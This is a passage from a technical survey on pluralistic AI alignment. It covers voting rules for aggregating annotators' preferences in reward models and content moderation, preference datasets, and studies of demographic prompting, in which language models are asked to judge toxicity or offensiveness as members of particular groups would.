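This verdict depends on treating every objection as equally serious. Suppose seeing the comment is *h* times as bad for someone who finds it toxic as its removal is for someone who finds it harmless. Keeping it then does an average harm of 0.8*h* per person in group C, and removing it does an average harm of 0.9 per person in group A. If *h* is above 1.125, the comment should be removed under the same rule. Being insulted is plausibly more than an eighth worse than missing a comment one would have tolerated, so a rule based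 on approval rates alone may protect the wrong people.

Even with a better measure of harm, one small group with extreme views could control every decision. An owner might respond by requiring a minimum group size, or by refusing to count some objections at all. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle excludes interests such as wanting to harm others. A softer alternative is to give low scores extra weight without looking only at the lowest. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* presents a family of formulas that do this. If *n* groups have satisfaction levels *j*₁ to *j*ₙ, the overall score is

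*w*(α) = ((1/*n*) Σᵢ *j*ᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and larger values of α put more emphasis on the least satisfied groups. At α = 1 the formula is replaced by the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product. With each group counted equally, the example gives:

| α | Keep | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 0.378 | 0.383 |
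| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Infinite (least satisfied group only) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The verdict changes just above α = 1, and the data don't determine which value of α to use. The formula at least requires the owner to state how much extra weight the least satisfied groups get.

Tossing a coin would do better than either decision by the worst-off standard, since everyone would have a 50% chance of getting the result they wanted. But few people would accept that as a moderation policy. Conitzer and colleagues suggest instead building several systems for people who want different things. For example, a platform could let each community set its own filter. This works less well when the comment is a threat or a false rumour, because hiding it from group C doesn't stop others from acting on it. Separate systems also divide people, and they aren't an option for a government agency that needs a single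 one.

### How a single reward model merges groups

AI assistants face the same problem with every answer they write, usually without anyone having chosen a rule for combining people's judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model trained on comparisons from different people ranks answers by Borda count, which is why the college chatbot learned to leave out the Pell Grant. They also proved that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average usefulness from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

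*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. This can protect a minority if the available answers include a compromise. With only two answers, Borda count picks the one the majority prefers.

Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair of answers and then train the reward model on the winners. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Probably few developers think of this step as changing the voting system. Under Copeland's rule, a 51% to 49% win counts as much as a unanimous one.

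The choice of rule matters even if every annotator has the same weight. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three answers, here called X, Y and Z:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

Three well-established voting rules each pick a different winner here. Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs picks Y.

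Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose a question about grief has two answers, one secular and one religious, and 52% of annotators prefer the secular one while 48% prefer the religious one. The secular answer wins. Then a second religious answer is added that says the same thing slightly more clumsily, and everyone likes it less than the original. The secular answer is preferred by 52% over each alternative. But the original religious answer is preferred by 48% over the secular one and by 100% over its own copy, an average of 74%, so it now ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

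Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The average is 5. If the third person claims to think it deserves 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to their real rating. Using the median instead would give 6 in both cases, so exaggerating would achieve nothing. This is probably a minor problem while annotators know little about how companies use their ratings, but it would be more serious if they knew they were representing a group.

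Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing who gave each rating. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, which should be wide if people disagree about it. They tested this on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without giving the model the instruction behind each choice. When ranking answers by the low end of the range, the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of attempts to trick a chatbot, compared with 25% for a standard reward model, but was about two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. Using the low end resembles a worst-off rule, but it doesn't show whose objections the score reflects. The disagreement in this test also came from two sets of instructions, and it may be easier to detect than disagreement between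 groups of people.

### Separate reward models and a worst-off rule

Developers can instead combine judgements by an explicit rule. Conitzer and colleagues propose training a model to predict a person's rating of an answer from that person's features, applying it to a representative sample of people, and combining the predictions by the chosen rule. The combined rating becomes the reward for training the assistant. This is close to jury learning, but it uses the jury's predicted ratings for training instead of moderation.

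Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group and then protect the group that is worst off. Their method doesn't need demographic features, because it finds the groups from people's choices:

1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices.
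3. Each reward model trains on its own annotators' choices. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the assignments settle.
4. The assistant writes answers, and the method finds the group whose reward model scores them lowest.
5. Training adjusts the assistant to raise that group's score, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.

To show why this might be necessary, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on comparisons from two groups with different preferences and varied the groups' relative size. The table shows how often it predicted each group's choices correctly:

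| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 | 72% | 42% |

At ten to one, the model is less accurate for the minority than random guessing, which would be right half the time. Most of the drop in accuracy has already happened at two to one, so a group doesn't have to be tiny for a single reward model to fail it.

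The evidence for the remedy is weaker. GPT-4 compared each assistant's answers with the original model's for three pairs of groups. For the minority groups, answers from the worst-off method won 56% to 60% of the time, against 45% to 46% for an assistant trained on ten-to-one data with a single reward model. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe training their separate reward models on evenly split groups, so the fairest comparison is probably with a single reward model trained on an even split, which won 52% to 54% for the same groups. The test had only 50 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, although the worst-off method did better for both groups in all three pairs.

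The annotators in that experiment were also simulated: GPT-4 followed a written description of each group's preferences. Such groups are much easier to separate than real ones. The method sorted every user correctly after four rounds, whereas Sorensen and colleagues found that clusters captured much less of the disagreement in some datasets of real people. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. The worst-off method satisfied both groups with short, positive reviews, whereas any decision in the three-group example disappoints most of at least one group.

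Scores from different groups' reward models cannot be compared directly, because the usual training formula depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding five points to every score from one group's model would fit the data equally well, but it could change which group counts as worst off. To compare the groups, a developer has to set a common zero point and scale, which means deciding how one group's dissatisfaction compares with another's.

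Recent theory suggests that fairer rules need somewhat better data. If each person compares only one pair of answers, a population that doesn't care which answer it gets looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and optimize for any chosen welfare rule, including one that protects the worst off. This is a modest requirement, but the dataset has to record which comparisons came from the same person.

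### Preference datasets that record who rated

The best-known datasets that do this are PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) and Community Alignment, which was collected at Meta. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes Community Alignment and is the source of the figures in the table, which compares both datasets with HH.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
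|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Keeps annotators separate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons per annotator (median) | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Community Alignment covers the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and includes samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Some prompts have at least ten annotators, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same answers, which they can't do with PRISM. Ten people are still too few to measure a small group's view of one prompt, since a group with a 10% share would have one member among them on average.

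Zhang and colleagues found that recording who gave each rating isn't enough if the answers people choose from are too similar. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using answers written to reflect different values, and people's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression rather than tradition and security. By the researchers' measure, these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. If an annotator wants a religious answer but sees four secular ones, a reward model can't learn that preference from their choice.

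To test the effect on training, the researchers kept PRISM's prompts and varied how the candidate answers were produced. With PRISM's original answers from 21 models, four training methods had little success shifting a model towards any of the four values. When the researchers instead asked a single model for four answers representing diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time. This shows that a model can learn a value from more varied answers, but not that real groups would prefer what it learned, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in training and judged the results.

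### Three ways for a model to reflect disagreement

An assistant doesn't always have to settle on one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes three alternatives, which would give different replies to the question of whether the comment about group C is toxic:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the range of reasonable views. It would explain why most people in groups B and C object and most in group A don't.
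- A *steerably pluralistic* model takes on a view that someone specifies. If told to answer as group C would, it would probably say "toxic".
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does. It would say "toxic" 29% of the time.

Each of these requires its own choice about whose views count: which views are reasonable enough to include, which ones users may steer the model towards, or which population the model should match. Presenting a range of views can also make a fringe opinion seem as well supported as a common one. The platform would still need a rule for whether to remove the comment.

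Training an assistant to follow preferences may make it worse at matching a population's views. *Roadmap* compared models' answers to questions from international opinion surveys with the answers of people in the US. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between them was 0.37 for the base model of Llama 2 13B and 0.53 after further training. Other models showed the same pattern, although all of them are now several generations old.

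Presenting a range of views may be easier. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that ordinary training is compatible with this aim because long answers often include several perspectives. *VITAL* (2025) found that simply prompting a model covered more views on health questions than a more complicated system combining several models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses feedback to train a single small model to present several views, without separate models for different communities.

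Steering is harder to evaluate because a model can give the expected answer for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed an organization's own way of making decisions. In one area, models reached the right decision about equally often, even though some followed the organization's method much more closely than others. Similarly, a model told to answer as group C might label a comment "toxic" because it labels most comments about group C that way, and so mislabel those that group C finds harmless.

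## Asking a language model to judge as a member of a group

A platform that has no annotators from a particular group can still tell a language model to judge a comment as a member of that group would. Researchers call this *demographic prompting*. It needs no ratings or extra training, but it works only if the model has learned from its training text how people in that group judge comments. In most tests, adding a demographic profile to the prompt has made predictions of text ratings slightly better or somewhat worse, with no reliable pattern. In a 2026 test of 23 models, it moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings away from those of Black annotators.

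### From a profile to a prediction

The prompt combines a profile, a question and a text. A typical example, from *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), asks how toxic a text would seem to a white, liberal woman aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree, and lists five answers from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". Other prompts address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman") or imitate an interview, with a question about gender and the reply already filled in.

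Researchers commonly get a rating from a language model in one of two ways. The simpler way is to let the model write an answer. The other uses the probabilities the model gives to each possible next piece of text. If the prompt labels the answers A to E and stops just before the letter, researchers can read off the probabilities of the five letters and scale them to add up to 1. This gives them a predicted label distribution without asking the same question many times. The distribution may differ from what the model would write if it answered freely.

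Researchers can then compare the model's prediction with one annotator's rating, the group's average rating or the full distribution of the group's ratings. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) suggests that this choice explains some of the conflicting results, because a group's average is easier to estimate than its individual members' judgements.

The method comes from survey research. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 backstories based on real survey participants, and the model reproduced many of the links between people's backgrounds and their answers. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a later study in which a version of GPT-3 matched partisan differences over COVID-19 policy in 84% of cases. Its training text included nothing from after October 2019, so it can't have copied those answers from polls about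 the pandemic, but partisan opinion in the US is unusually easy to predict.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of opinions by putting 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models and comparing the answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. They told the models which group to answer as in three ways: through the answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to the group's, but the groups that the models represented badly without a profile were still represented badly with one. Further training on human feedback had also made the models' answers less like those of the US public as a whole, and one model trained this way gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

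### Scoring a predicted label distribution

Santurkar and colleagues also introduced the similarity score that later studies apply to text ratings. It uses the *earth mover's distance*, which treats each distribution as a set of piles of earth, one pile per answer. The distance is the amount of earth someone would have to move to turn one set into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it travels. Confusing "not offensive" with "very offensive" therefore counts four times as much as confusing two neighbouring answers.

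Suppose there are *K* answers in order. Let *P*ₖ be the share of the model's probability on answer *k* or lower, and *Q*ₖ the share of annotators who chose answer *k* or lower. Then

EMD = Σₖ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|, for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1

*s* = 1 − EMD / (*K* − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the model and the annotators rated every item at opposite ends of the scale.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four women rated a Reddit comment that swore about men making laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle answer and one found it very offensive. The table compares their ratings with the prediction of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted with a woman's profile.

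| | A (not offensive at all) | B | C | D | E (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model's prediction | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Women, running total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Model, running total | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.30, so the score is 1 − 1.30/4 = 0.675, which the paper gives as 0.67.

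Four men rated the same comment, two choosing B and two choosing C. If the answers are scored from 0 to 1 in equal steps, the men's and women's ratings both average 0.375. Comparing the averages would show no difference between the groups, although the men's ratings clustered near the middle and the women's were split between the extremes.

The score also has weaknesses. Without a profile, the model mostly chose C and D and scored 0.64 against the women's ratings, so the profile seems to have improved the score slightly. Yet with the profile, the model's average rating fell from 0.62 to 0.05, which is further from the women's average of 0.375 than before. A model that gave every answer a 20% chance would have scored 0.85, because a flat prediction overlaps with the ratings of almost any divided group.

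Occhipinti and colleagues therefore added a check that is harder for vague predictions to pass. A prediction counts as correct only if the model's most probable answer is also the group's most common one.

### Whose ratings a model matches by default

Developers often use a language model as an annotator without giving it a profile. Its ratings then have a *default perspective*, meaning they match some groups' ratings better than others'.

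The most consistent finding is that models match white annotators better than Black ones. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. The models' answers were generally closer to white annotators' averages than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Some of this gap is probably noise, because POPQUORN's averages for Black annotators rest on few ratings per comment.

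Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, avoided this problem by measuring the distance to each annotator's own rating. On POPQUORN's five-point scales, ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators' on offensiveness, and about 0.15 points further on politeness. The distance on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age, or roughly 0.4 points between the ages of 20 and 60, which is twice the racial gap. But demographic features explained little of the variation in distance, and Schäfer and colleagues conclude that neither model has a clear default persona.

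About 79% of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings come from white annotators, and Black annotators tend to give the same comments higher ratings. A model that predicted the overall average perfectly would therefore be closer to white annotators, so this kind of gap could arise even if the model hadn't absorbed white people's views in particular. As with a majority vote, a developer who uses the model as a generic annotator gets labels that suit the largest group best.

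Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, checked whether such gaps hold beyond one dataset. They compared ratings by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 219,000 human ratings of offensiveness and hate speech from five datasets. Both models' ratings were closer to women's in four datasets and to men's in the fifth. They were closer to Hispanic annotators' ratings than to white annotators' in one dataset, and closer to white annotators' in two others. Only the gap between white and Black annotators appeared in all five, and it too depended on how the researchers combined each group's ratings.

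They then used a regression to find what predicts whether a model gives exactly the same rating as an annotator, which happened about 60% of the time. Race, gender and the choice of dataset together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means the regression explains nothing. This rose to 0.213 when they added how much people disagreed about the comment, how severe the annotator was compared with others who rated it, and how closely the annotator agreed with their own group. Models matched severe annotators more often, perhaps because developers train them to avoid offensive content.

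That comparison understates how much demographics matter. The larger regression also includes the annotator's rating, and some of the other factors depend on that rating, so part of the improvement comes from how the regression was constructed. The racial gap remained after the adjustment. If the match rate for comparable white annotators is 60%, the gap corresponds to a rate of about 57% for Black annotators.

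Occhipinti and colleagues used the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy ratings from Orlikowski and colleagues' dataset. They dropped very small groups, which left 7,210 texts with 43,402 ratings. They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in base and instruction-tuned versions.

Across all three tasks, the models were closest to white, college-educated annotators. The average gap in similarity between white and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 is like moving 19% of the annotators by one step. The gap between men and women was less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

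To rule out noise, the researchers repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. Most of the base models' racial gap disappeared, but every instruction-tuned model was still closer to white annotators. The education result is less general. When rating offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less.

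These studies share data, so they are not independent evidence. Sun and colleagues and Schäfer and colleagues both used the POPQUORN ratings, which also supply two of Occhipinti and colleagues' three tasks and one of Alipour and colleagues' five datasets. Several datasets support the finding about Black annotators, but fewer than one would expect from the number of papers.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) looked for a default perspective in a different way. For each "ghost prediction", a case in which a model chose a label that no annotator had chosen, they calculated how unusual the choice was compared with the model's behaviour on other texts. They summarized the results in three numbers, then computed the same numbers for each human annotator to find those most similar to the model. Larger models tended to be more confident in their ghost predictions than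 smaller ones.

Lai and colleagues compared demographic groups using only the annotators in D3CODE, the dataset covering 21 countries. If closeness to the model were unrelated to demographics, about 25% of every group would be among the closest quarter of annotators. When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets, that quarter included about 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The pattern was almost identical for four models from two companies, and the researchers suggest the cause is a shortage of African perspectives in the models' training text.

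The evidence for that is weak. There were 169 of these African men, so 22% is only about one standard error below 25%. The agreement between models adds little support, because each comparison uses the same annotators and the models' three-number profiles seem nearly interchangeable. When the researchers built the profiles from D3CODE itself, the pattern disappeared, and the African men's figure rose to 27% for one of the Llama models.

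### Model, task and wording

If a model's default judgements suit some groups better than others, including a demographic profile in the prompt might correct this. Results have varied with the model, the task and small details of the prompt.

Beck and colleagues ran 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and writers' opinions on disputed topics. Profiles often changed the answers. The most extreme case was a small model called Dolly, which changed more than 80% of its answers on some data, although models of that family mostly predicted individual ratings no better than chance. For the two best models, a profile made predictions of individual ratings slightly more accurate:

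| Model | Toxicity, no profile | Toxicity, with profile | Sentiment, no profile | Sentiment, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 43% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| OPT-IML | 42% | 45% | 28% | 32% |

Beck and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted each text's aggregated label by asking for a rating under five different profiles and taking the majority. OPT-IML's accuracy on sentiment rose from 27% to 35%, but its accuracy on opinions about global warming fell from 57% to 52%.

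Some of these gains can't come from knowing who the annotators were. Five of the datasets didn't include the necessary demographic features, so the researchers used profiles of annotators from another dataset. OPT-IML's accuracy at detecting toxicity still rose from 58% to 64% on one of the five, a set of news-site comments. A likely reason is that a majority vote over five slightly different prompts is more reliable than a single answer, whatever the prompts say about the annotator.

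Schäfer and colleagues tested for this sort of effect with placebo profiles that gave a height, a zodiac sign, a house number, a favourite colour and something the person enjoys. Real profiles changed GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points on offensiveness and 0.25 on politeness. Placebos sometimes changed the ratings more. The researchers still consider the demographic changes more systematic, because their size depended on the profile. Claude's politeness ratings, for instance, changed by 0.16 points for the youngest profiles and 0.26 for the oldest, while no particular zodiac sign or house number stood out. This suggests that the models made some use of age, but the comparison didn't measure whether their ratings moved closer to those of older people.

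The wording of the instruction also affects a model's answers. When Beck and colleagues paraphrased the instruction without changing its meaning or the profile, up to 35% of OPT-IML's answers changed on one dataset. If a developer tries only one prompt and gets a better result, the improvement may come from the prompt's wording rather than the profile.

Naming only the group doesn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues asked models how offensive "a White person" would think a text is. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict Black annotators' offensiveness ratings but made no difference for GPT-4. It made both models worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings. Some models often refused to answer, particularly when the prompt mentioned Black people. Refusals can distort the comparison if a model mostly skips the texts on which groups disagree.

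More detail doesn't reliably help either. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the recorded features on five tasks with five small open models. Agreement with annotators was usually highest with one to three features, or with none. On the toxicity task, adding sexual orientation and political affiliation raised Mistral's kappa (agreement beyond chance) from 0.276 to 0.323. None of the five models did best with all eight features. On the politeness task, four of the five did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

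Short profiles do better partly because the best result was chosen from many combinations. Eight features can form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, but only one full set, so the best pair had many more chances to score well by luck. Luck can't explain the whole advantage, because there are 70 sets of four and these generally did worse than smaller sets. But a developer choosing a combination would have to check it on new ratings from the group, and the main reason to use the method was to avoid needing such ratings.

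*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine types of prompt on 100 of the Pew survey questions, using five open models and eight combinations of race and gender. The simulated answers matched real ones best for Black people and worst for white people, the reverse of the usual result for text ratings. The interview format worked better than addressing the model directly. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from real answers was 0.12 with an interview that stated race and gender explicitly and 0.14 with a direct instruction to be a person of that race and gender. Random answers would give 0.25.

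Two much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers by this measure. Llama often identified the answer most of a group had chosen, but in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%. A model can therefore score well or badly depending on whether a researcher compares its top answer or its whole distribution.

Occhipinti and colleagues tried an interview format on text ratings and got the opposite result. The format reduced the benefit of profiles for instruction-tuned models by 0.020 on average, enough to make the profiles' effect negative for all 16 groups. The benefit hardly changed for base models. The two studies differ in their tasks, models and wording, so it isn't clear what reversed the result. A prompt that works well on a survey evidently needs testing again before anyone uses it to rate comments.

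### Which groups a profile helps

An average over all groups can hide large effects on particular ones. Occhipinti and colleagues measured the effect of a profile by comparing each model's similarity score with and without it, using the same group's ratings both times. A positive change means that the model's ratings became more similar to those of the people the profile describes.

Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. They also made the base models' top answer match the group's most common answer more often, so the improvement wasn't just an effect of vague predictions. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, profiles helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two, and the average effect was close to zero.

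Profiles moved the instruction-tuned models closer to white annotators, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, but further from Black annotators, Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss for a single feature was 0.033, for Black annotators, with a plausible range from 0.020 to 0.048. Base models improved for all of these groups.

Most of the harm occurred on the offensiveness task. On intimacy, only Black annotators had a reliable loss (0.018), and on politeness no minority group had a loss. The table shows the offensiveness results for instruction-tuned models. The first two columns of numbers use a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is a fifth of a step on the five-point scale.

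| Profile | How much higher the group really rates than the average annotator | How much the profile raised the model's ratings | Change in similarity to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | −0.087 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |

Black annotators rate comments as more offensive than average, but models given a Black annotator's profile raised their ratings by about 50% more than the real difference. Women rate almost the same as everyone else, so a woman's profile should have changed nothing on average, but the models raised their ratings for that profile too. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype of who takes offence, and these results are good evidence for that.

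Exaggeration alone can't explain the worse fit, though. Suppose a model starts at the overall average, 0.052 below Black annotators. Raising its ratings by 0.080 would put it 0.028 above them, which is closer than before. To lose as much similarity as they did, the models must either have started too high or raised their ratings on the wrong comments. The first explanation fits the paper's finding that the more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more similarity the model lost, with a correlation of −0.93. If instruction-tuned models already rate comments as too offensive, even a profile that raised their ratings by the right amount would make them less accurate. The Asian profile points to the second explanation, since the loss in similarity was larger than the average change in ratings, which means some ratings must have risen while others fell.

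The pattern is reversed for politeness. Without a profile, the models rated emails at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.58 for the annotators. Profiles tended to raise the models' ratings, which brought them closer to the annotators' ratings. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differs from the average. Asian annotators, for example, rated emails 0.027 less polite than average, while an Asian profile made instruction-tuned models rate them 0.029 more polite. A developer who saw only the better score could easily conclude that the model had learned Asian annotators' perspective, when the profile had only offset the model's general tendency to underrate politeness.

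The study compares base and instruction-tuned versions of 11 models, which helps narrow down the cause of the uneven effect. Each pair shares the same initial training, so the effect must arise during the later training. That training includes several stages, and the comparison doesn't show which one is responsible. Teaching a model to be careful about offence towards minorities might lead it to predict offence whenever a prompt mentions a minority group, but the experiments don't test this.

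Switching from an instruction-tuned model to a base model would lose more similarity to annotators than a profile adds. Base models gained 0.014 from profiles, but instruction-tuned models started 0.077 ahead. Among the instruction-tuned models, size correlated strongly with similarity to annotators (0.85), but across all 23 models it had almost no correlation with the benefit of a profile (0.016). Occhipinti and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two errors. A model can misjudge the text, which makes it wrong about every group, or it can misjudge how one group differs from the rest. Larger models make fewer errors of the first kind, and a profile is supposed to fix the second.

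### Which models the studies tested

Most of these experiments used models that were small or already old by late 2026.

| Study | Models | What they predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Nine from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, up to 178 billion parameters | Survey answers |
| Beck and colleagues | 17, including InstructGPT, OPT-IML, Flan-T5 and Dolly | Text ratings |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and seven open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | Text ratings |
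| Schäfer and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Text ratings |
| Alipour and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Text ratings, no profiles |
| Lutz and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and 32B, Gemma 3 27B | Survey answers, self-descriptions |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek-R1 7B, Gemma 3 12B | Text ratings |
| Lai and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B | Text ratings, no profiles |
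| Occhipinti and colleagues | 23 versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, from 4 to 70 billion parameters | Text ratings |

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, to simulate survey samples. It compared a fast and a slow way of generating the answers. The fast way was at least as faithful and much cheaper, but both differed meaningfully from the real samples. So simulated surveys still have this problem with newer models.

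None of the rating studies in the table covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably judge texts more accurately overall, since accuracy was strongly correlated with model size in Occhipinti and colleagues' test. It is harder to guess whether they also respond better to a profile, because the test showed no relationship between size and response to a profile, and included no models above 70 billion parameters. A developer can find out by running a model with and without the profile on texts that members of the group have already rated. If the profile doesn't bring the model's ratings closer to theirs, it is unlikely to do so on texts they haven't rated.

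## Predicting a group's average, its spread and its individual members

A model that simulates a group might aim to match the group's average rating, the spread of ratings around that average, or the rating that each member gives. A method can do well on one of these targets and badly on the others. Suppose five members of a group rate a comment from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very toxic), and two models predict their ratings:

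| | The five members' ratings, in order | Average | Average error per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | |
| Model A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Model B | 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 3.2 |

Both models predict the average correctly. Model A captures none of the disagreement. Model B reproduces it exactly but assigns the ratings to the wrong people, so its error per member is twice Model A's.

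Yes-or-no questions are simpler, because the average determines the spread. If 40% of a group would answer "toxic", the other 60% would answer "harmless". But these shares don't show which members would answer "toxic".

### The average

Estimating how a group would judge an item, as opposed to giving one's own judgement, is called *perspective-taking*. People can do it as well as models, and *From Fallback to Frontline* compares the two. Both try to estimate the *group mean*, which for a comment *x* and a group *g* is

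*f*\*(*x*, *g*) = E[*Y*ₕ(*x*)]

Here *Y*ₕ(*x*) is 1 if group member *h* would call the comment toxic and 0 if not, and E means the average over all members, so the group mean is the share of the group that would call the comment toxic. Researchers have to estimate this share unless they ask every member. They can ask some members for their own ratings, or ask a person or a model what percentage of the group would call the comment toxic.

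If researchers average *k* estimates, the expected squared error is

μ² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V*/*k*

The bias, μ, is the average difference between the estimates and the group mean. *V* is the variance of the estimates around their own average, and γ is the correlation between two annotators' errors. Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows, so adding annotators can't remove a bias or an error they share.

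Suppose people underestimate a group mean by 0.1 on average, their estimates have a variance of 0.04, and their errors correlate at 0.25. One person's expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Averaging ten people's estimates reduces it to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.023, and adding more people cannot reduce it below 0.02. A single estimate from a model with a larger bias of 0.15 but a variance of only 0.001 has an expected squared error of 0.0235, about the same as the ten-person average. Asking the model again hardly helps, because it gives nearly the same answer each time.

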